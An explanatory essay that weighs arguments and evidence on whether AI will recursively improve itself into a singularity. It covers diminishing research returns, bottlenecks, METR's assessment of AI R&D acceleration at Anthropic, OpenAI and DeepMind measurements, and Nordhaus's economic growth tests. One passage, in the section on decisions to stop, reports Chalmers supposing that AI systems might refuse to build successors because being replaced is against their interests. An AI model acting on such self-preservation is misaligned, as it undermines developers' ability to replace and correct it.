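According to Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn certain facts about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the fine points of definition, and that later models will at some point surpass people just as plainly. His reply addresses the definition of intelligence but not the need for experiments, which could slow even a very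 intelligent researcher.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad argues that fast growth rarely lasts, so anyone who predicts that it will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs very good evidence. He does not claim that a singularity is physically impossible.

His main reason is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Research productivity in chip-making also fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

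Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, described a similar effect, the complexity brake, in which progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. *Lossy self-improvement* applies the idea to the AI systems of 2026. It argues that models become central to their own development, but friction grows with the effort, and extra agents increasingly repeat one another's work.

Falling research productivity could rule out a singularity altogether, depending on r, the returns to research. In Thorstad's own example of chips, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That puts r at about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for a runaway loop. Chips did not do the research, and twice as many transistors would not have done twice as much of it. But the example shows that a steep fall in research productivity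 is compatible with a runaway loop.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this reply for AI software, arguing that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated the research. Another reply is that returns diminish only within a given approach to building AI. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that self-improving systems would find a new approach with easy ideas still left to find, but doubts that systems good at exploiting known methods will smoothly become good at inventing new ones. Estimates of r for AI are scattered around 1, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

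### Bottlenecks

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory, because someone would still have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. He thinks AI might speed up all of this work, but not make it thousands of times faster overnight.

Data could be another bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why optimists expect AI to overcome it. In mathematics and programming, a model can write its own exercises, keep the answers that pass an automatic check and use them to train its successor. It can also practise in simulated environments, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. Most work outside these fields has no such check, so optimists are counting on AI to find a way to learn from much less data.

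Bottlenecks mostly delay a singularity or limit how fast progress can become. They would prevent one only if a necessary step stayed slow permanently. As long as AI can gradually take over or avoid the slow steps, progress might come in bursts with long waits between them. That would weaken a forecast of sudden change by a particular year, but not the idea that machines will eventually far surpass people.

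### From better computers to greater intelligence

The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while results improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

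The shape of the curve depends on the scale, which weakens this argument. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points each decade improves in a straight line on the rating scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every decade. Chalmers noted that rescaling can make his own argument succeed or fail.

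In a discussion of *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a critic points out that some tasks reward extra intelligence only slightly, some reward it exponentially, and others are practically impossible below a certain level. Self-improvement depends on how much a better AI speeds up AI research. Thorstad's examples show that more computing power alone may bring modest gains on familiar tasks, but they do not measure that speedup.

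### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam tried to estimate the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI. He concluded that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to automate its own research at some point, but thinks diminishing returns would still hold back progress.

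Part of Naam's case is that AI needs more help with real research than its benchmark scores suggest. In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he also cites OpenAI's data on its own research. He reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

A rough calculation from those two figures can produce a gap of the size Naam describes. Going from 1 to 124 takes about seven doublings. If seven doublings of AI activity raise the number of experiments by 60%, each doubling adds about 7%, which is an elasticity of roughly 0.1. If AI activity also rises in proportion to software efficiency, the loop sustains itself only when 0.1 × r is above 1. It has a tenth of the strength it needs if r is 1, and about a fifth if r is 2.1, the higher estimate for AI.

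The result of this calculation depends on r and on how strongly research responds to extra AI work. The second is especially uncertain. Experiments need chips as well as agents, so the number of experiments may rise slowly even if agents make each one more informative. Agents also do useful work besides starting new experiments. And extra AI work may achieve less while people still have to direct it than it would if AI could do the whole job.

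Cunningham and colleagues used staff estimates that imply a much smaller gap. Those estimates give 9% per index point, and 15% is required, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger, or more if the 9% is too high. The factors of 1.7 and ten differ largely because the two calculations count different things as research progress.

The choice of capability scale need not affect such estimates. If Epoch AI doubled every score on its index, each point would add half as much research, but a given gain in efficiency would bring twice as many points, so the two changes would cancel out. This works only if the calculation uses the same index for both relationships, over the same range of models. A curve that flattens on a test marked out of 100 can't be combined with a measure of research speed in this way, because the score would have to flatten near 100 even if the underlying ability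 kept growing.

That criticism applies more strongly to Naam's second article, which is about how much large teams of agents add. Some models of an intelligence explosion assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Naam reports that one by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes doubling the researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviewed, larger teams solved many problems faster, but their gains on harder problems grew logarithmically at best. With logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, which is too little to sustain the loop. Naam would like more data, and a result on today's agents and tests may not hold for better agents working on open research questions.

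The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from recent progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics because persistence can uncover many ideas that people have overlooked, as Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. His comparison of AI research to mathematics is strongest where a computer can check the result with little computation, and weaker where testing an idea means training a large model.

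Naam's estimate is a good reason to doubt that the loop was sustaining itself in 2026. It is a weaker guide to 2040, because its inputs describe current systems and he accepts that a conceptual breakthrough could change them. Smith, introducing Naam's article, predicts that AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion.

### Problems that are hard for any computer

Some sceptics argue that the difficulty of the problems themselves is an obstacle. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that exponentially better machines gain little on problems whose difficulty grows exponentially or faster. One standard example is 3-SAT, in which a computer must find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, so with this method a computer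 a million times faster could handle only about 20 more variables in the same time.

Cleverer methods need fewer attempts, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that the work would still grow exponentially. For every algorithm, the hardest cases would take at least some fixed percentage more work with each extra variable. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables, so the average percentage added per variable shrinks towards zero as the puzzles get larger.

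The result removes one premise from the hardness argument, that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Sceptics can no longer rely on the many claims about other problems that researchers derived from that premise. The result also refutes a stronger version of the premise, which had supported further claims of hardness.

But much of the argument still holds. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow for large puzzles. The P versus NP question, which remains open, is equivalent to asking whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n. If P and NP are different, no such algorithm exists. Mathematicians have also proved, without assuming that P and NP are different, that some problems need exponential time, such as working out who can force a win in a version of chess played on boards of any size. Other problems, such as deciding whether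 an arbitrary program will ever stop, have no general algorithm.

The best reply to Walsh, which does not depend on the refutation, is that these limits concern exact answers to the hardest cases, which AI research rarely needs. Human researchers face the same limits and have still made AI much better. Even SAT solvers improved rapidly in practice while the hypothesis stood.

A more direct argument against the Singularity would be a proof that designing better AI has steeply diminishing returns. If the speed of improvement rose only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion. Nobody has proved this. As things stand, computational hardness limits what a superintelligence could do, but it does not prevent machines from becoming far more capable than people.

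### Decisions to stop

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might use law, money or force to prevent it. The machines might also refuse to build successors, either because people designed them to refuse or because they saw that being replaced was not in their interests.

A supporter could answer that a single AI+ that wanted to create better systems would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that system comes first. If others already exist, they might be able to hold it back. Rivalry between countries makes it harder for humans to keep a ban on the research. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the risks would not lead the government to block the research, since a foreign power might then get there first.

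## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

By late 2026, AI was probably speeding up AI research at the leading laboratories. Reasonable estimates from the data range from about 1.2 times to a little over 2 times the speed without AI. People were still choosing what to work on. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies' own records, and Anthropic, which appears to have sped up most, has withheld much of it.

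### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the findings at length.

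The main published number behind this judgement comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the scores would rise as much in one year as they used to in almost two.

METR's staff estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. The estimate is subjective because nobody can observe the same company doing the same research without AI. METR is confident that computing power for training did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But more hiring may have contributed, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

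Only AI's share of the acceleration counts towards the research speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so the research speed-up is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 give speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1.

A doubling surprised many people, including some at METR. According to a German version of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had doubted it because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on ever more computing power. METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

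Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka lists some of what is missing:

- estimates of how much faster training had become
- the split of progress between computing power, data and algorithms
- forecasts for future models
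- the analysis of several bottlenecks

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

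There is some reason to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration.

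### How the choice of models and dates affects the result

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on models the public has never used. Anthropic's figure, in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. High scores at the end of a series have a large effect on its slope. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the released models could still argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, with no lasting change of pace.

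Such a jump could have an ordinary cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, suggests that Mythos Preview may have been a larger model than usual, in which case progress could later fall back towards the old trend. METR's data on training and on three later models make that less likely. The same article says Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to the tests in its own index, which would inflate the scores. The published evidence does not rule this out.

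The ratio of 1.9 depends as much on the baseline as on the new models. METR warns that the baseline, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, may have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20% higher, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, and if it were 50% higher, to about 1.3.

There is reason to suspect that METR's 19-month baseline is low. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, improve two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it had none on the market for roughly the first year of the baseline. Since October 2025, reasoning models have dominated. Part of the ratio may come from the switch to reasoning models.

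A similar speedup had happened before. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI systems were of little use as researchers then, so the pace of progress on such an index can nearly double without AI doing the research.

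In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up must improve faster than the frontier for a time, and it can do so partly because others have already shown what works. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computation addresses only part of this explanation, since a laboratory can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

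Some errors could have the opposite effect. METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

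The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If a project needs all of these, the steps that agents do worst determine how much human work remains.

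The rise in success over time is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As they learn what agents do well, they may delegate more of those tasks, and agents would then succeed more often even if they had not improved. Researchers may also start to delegate harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in the mix of tasks could account for part of the gain.

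The grading is imperfect too. For its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. It also counted successes in which a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

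OpenAI's use of agents has grown far faster than their success rates. In October the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. These figures measure what goes into research, so they would be the same even if half the agents were repeating one another's work.

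People were still supplying most of the main ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the researchers on the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training said all its central ideas came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that a person came up with the main idea, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

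iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is about 1.2 times the second, but they cover overlapping periods and different sets of models, so the comparison is a weak test of whether OpenAI has sped up.

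A second measure, perplexity, shows a sharper change. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower value is better. OpenAI's figures hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly in 2026, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. METR, however, gave AI most of the credit at Anthropic. The companies may differ, or the analysts may have divided the credit differently.

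### Google DeepMind's measurements

In its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up of its AI research, according to iXBT's summary, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI was writing more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled 11.9% of proposed code changes without human work in September, up from 7.5% in April.

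DeepMind relied on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists and on an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, 1.3 times as fast as the earlier rate of 0.091. With only about six months of new data, the difference was not statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with both no acceleration and an acceleration at the bottom of the range METR gave for Anthropic. Argon itself scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

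| Company | Recent progress | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AECI since October 2025 | Its own earlier rate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.118 index points a month since April 2026 | Its own earlier rate, 0.091 | 1.3, not significant |
| OpenAI | 16.4 index points a year since August 2025 | Epoch AI's rate for the frontier, 14 | 1.2 |

The three ratios come from different indexes and do not rank the companies. None of them separates AI's contribution from other causes.

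Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* summarises an interview from the end of November in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement had sped up the company's development and improved its models. He meant the term in its weak sense, AI that helps people build the next model. Google had released several models since Argon, so the situation may have changed in six weeks. But he gave no measurements, and the October report remains the better evidence.

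### From more code to more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives other figures besides the eightfold rise in code per engineer, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* lists several of them. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

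There is much less room to cut the cost of Anthropic's real training runs than the 52-fold gain on that test might suggest, because engineers have already spent years optimising the code for those runs.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times more code might affect research output. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with the code, and that people divide their time sensibly. In the simplest economic model, each researcher's output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

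One might expect the answer to depend heavily on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this, as it did earlier for researchers and computing power. Kwa found that it hardly matters:

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time on code now | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
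| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

In the first row, extra code is of little use without more thinking, so researchers spend less time coding. They can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made them enormously faster at it, which frees a lot of time for other work. In the last row, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers code nearly all day and need only a modest gain in speed to produce eight times as much. The two effects almost cancel out, but only because the increase is about eightfold. σ would matter more for a much larger or smaller increase.

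The observation also rules out the extreme case in which every unit of research needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, freeing all the coding time would at most double the other work, and therefore the amount of code.

Kwa's estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code is worth what it used to be. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, with a wide margin of error. Allowing for both effects brings the estimate down to about 2. People also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool for viewing a project's task list. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the approach.

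Even 2.5 times more from each researcher does not make the laboratory 2.5 times faster, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (gain per researcher)^0.55 × (gain in computing power)^0.45

Eight times as much code amounts to about 2.5 times as much work per researcher. With computing power unchanged, that makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7). To double the pace of research, AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. The 1.7 figure matches the speed-up implied by METR's 80%, although the agreement is partly luck, since Kwa's data are from the spring and the exponents are guesses.

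### What researchers report about themselves

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold gain would make research about 3.9 times as fast, well above the rate at which Anthropic's index has been growing.

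METR has reason to distrust such answers. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, sixteen developers listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

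The trial is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. But it showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them. The developers overestimated the tools' effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. If people reporting a fourfold gain made the same error, their real gain would be a little under threefold, which is still large. But nobody knows whether people's errors stay the same size as the tools improve.

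METR has not been able to settle the matter with another such trial because, according to Kwa, developers had come to value AI so much that they would no longer agree to work without it on randomly chosen tasks. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated their gain from AI at around twofold. These gains are self-reported, and the 2025 trial showed that such estimates can be wrong. In May 2026 METR raised the same problem with Anthropic's staff survey, and also criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions.

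"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which the company would have to be indifferent between having AI and having no AI but employees who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the article, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point. An engineer who now finishes a script in a quarter of the time might honestly report a fourfold gain and still fall far short of this standard.

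OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, and in a separate question it was 30% of their team's computing power. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Greenblatt's formula turns that into a research speed-up of 1.3 times, and the answer about computing power gives 1.2 times.

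These figures are well below those from the Slack polls, though that may partly reflect staff's reluctance to trade away colleagues. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, which suggests a larger benefit. The wording of the question evidently affects the answer strongly.

### Benchmarks and real work

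Naam's November article challenges the tests. On METR's chart of time horizons, Claude Mythos Preview completes tasks of about four hours with 80% success, and forecasters use later models' index scores to extend the line to them. Naam compared these projections with data from inside the companies. He found that agents with 80% success handled real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

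The newsletter Understanding AI gives one reason to expect such a gap, which is that benchmark tasks are self-contained, clearly defined and easy to check, while much real work has none of these qualities. METR's tests were also running out of hard tasks by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, so the upper end of the chart was already uncertain.

Some of the gap, however, comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, allowed for such a difference. If this difference accounts for the full factor of ten, benchmarks overstate real ability by three or four times rather than 33 or 41.

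The 80% standard also makes the real-world figures look especially low. At OpenAI, success fell from 46% to 35% when task length doubled. If the same rate of change holds for shorter tasks, agents would succeed half the time on tasks of a little over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 20 minutes. Agents often fail at real tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as vague instructions or a broken tool. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such failures, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

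Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% time horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If benchmarks overstated real-world ability by a constant factor, forecasts would be early by a fixed delay, which for a factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real-world ability also grows more slowly than benchmark performance, the delay keeps getting longer. Five months of data cannot establish slower growth, particularly when researchers may have been delegating harder tasks over the same period.

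This criticism does little to weaken the finding that AI speeds up research. METR's interviewees said that most of the benefit comes from AI that assists people, and an assistant with a short time horizon can save a researcher a great deal of time. The criticism does limit what the doubling shows, because the AECI also relies on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's models may have improved less than twice as fast at the open-ended work that full RSI would require.

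### How large the speed-up is

The lowest estimates of the speed-up, 1.2 to 1.3 times, come from OpenAI's survey of what its staff would give up. METR's assessment and Kwa's calculation both point to about 1.7 times at Anthropic. The true effect could be zero only if several unrelated kinds of data were seriously wrong. A speed-up of 3 times or more has little support beyond staff polls.

A speed-up of 1.7 over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues considered is about 3% per point, well below the 15% they estimated a self-sustaining loop would need. The gain per point could be twice as large if extra researchers duplicate much of one another's work, and larger still if most of the speed-up came with the latest models. On the higher estimate of r, the threshold is only about 7%, so the gain could be near it under favourable assumptions.

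METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It considers further acceleration a significant risk. One year of data is too little to distinguish a one-time increase in pace from the start of a continuing acceleration. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at 1.9 times the old rate through 2027, the increase was a one-time change, but if the rate reaches three or four times the old one without a matching rise in computing power or staff, the feedback is getting stronger.

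## Would the economy show that a singularity was near?

Outsiders can't check most of what the laboratories report about themselves, but anyone can look up how fast the economy is growing. The most direct attempt to use growth figures this way is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, circulated as a working paper in 2015 and published in 2021. He concluded that the singularity was not near, since most of his tests showed no sign of it and the other two indicated it was about a century away.

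Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a boundary after which growth rises rapidly, because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy. To date it, he uses the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, if human researchers improved computers at a steady pace, and an intelligence explosion could begin long before growth reached 20%.

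### Why cheap computing may not be enough

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth did not accelerate. Nordhaus explains that "the economy does not run on bits alone". People need physical goods such as food, and producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Cheaper computing transforms the economy only if it can replace these other things. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do so, here across the whole economy rather than in AI research alone.

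Economic growth depends partly on how consumers spend their money. If computing gets cheaper and people respond by spending a larger share of their income on it, fast-improving industries come to dominate the economy, and overall growth rises towards theirs. If people spend a smaller share, slow-improving industries such as nursing come to dominate, and overall growth falls. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for up to 89 categories of US consumption since 1929. On the whole, categories that became relatively cheaper lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. After 1990 such categories tended to gain share instead, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

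In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus treats a shift in spending as one possible route to a singularity. In his 2017 revision, he rules out that route because the economy as a whole could never grow faster than its fastest-improving industry.

Production has no such ceiling, because computers help to make more computers. In Nordhaus's model, this formula gives the growth rate of output:

growth of output = α × (improvement in capital + growth in the amount of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

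Capital here means equipment, buildings and software, and α is its share of national income. Suppose the labour force is constant and capital improves by 10% a year. If capital earns a third of all income and its amount grows by 5% a year, output grows by a third of the combined 15%, which is 5%. If capital earns 80% of income and its amount grows by 15% a year, output grows by 80% of the combined 25%, which is 20%. Capital improves at the same rate in both cases, but output grows faster in the second because capital accounts for more of production and a richer economy builds more capital.

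Whether α rises depends on the elasticity. If it is above 1, firms keep replacing workers with improving capital, and α rises towards 100%. If it is exactly 1, α stays the same and growth is steady. If it is below 1, firms can't do without workers, so labour takes a growing share of income and growth per person fades, however good the computers become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that growth can continue with an elasticity below 1 if technology also makes workers more productive, whereas Nordhaus assumes technology improves only capital.

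He simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and after about 70 years it is too high to fit on his chart. Wages also rise, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, even though workers' share of income is shrinking towards zero.

It takes so long because an elasticity of 1.25 is only a little above 1. At that value, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises in proportion to the fifth root of effective capital per worker, meaning its amount multiplied by its quality. For capital's share of income to go from a third to 80%, that ratio has to rise eightfold, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 8⁵, or about 33,000. At 15% a year, that takes 74 years. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI training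 has tripled every year. If effective capital per worker did the same, it would take less than ten years. But capital as a whole improves far more slowly, because most of it is buildings and ordinary machines. The 70-year wait also depends heavily on the assumed 10%.

Growth in this model keeps rising but is finite at every date, so the model has no mathematical singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model that does have one. In it, firms accumulate both machines and data, and data do not wear out. Output becomes infinite in finite time even though the model does not assume an elasticity above 1.

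### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out how the US economy should change as it approached a singularity and compared these predictions with official statistics. The table combines the tests of production from the 2015 paper and its revision.

| Expected change | What the data showed | Result | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative | Both |
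| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Up by 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive; reaches 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years | Both |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative | Both |
| Information capital becomes most of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% to 1.6% of capital in 1990–2012, but information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% | Positive; more than 100 years away | Both |
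| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | Fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative | 2015 |
| Real wages grow ever faster | Grew by 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative | 2015 |
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | Revision |
| Productivity that the statistics miss shows up outside the computer industries | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative | Revision |

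Each version has six of these tests, and only two are positive in each. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, the 2021 article has the same six tests as the revision. The article's evidence is older than its publication date suggests. The capital stock data file that Nordhaus released with it dates from June 2014, long before companies spent heavily on large AI models.

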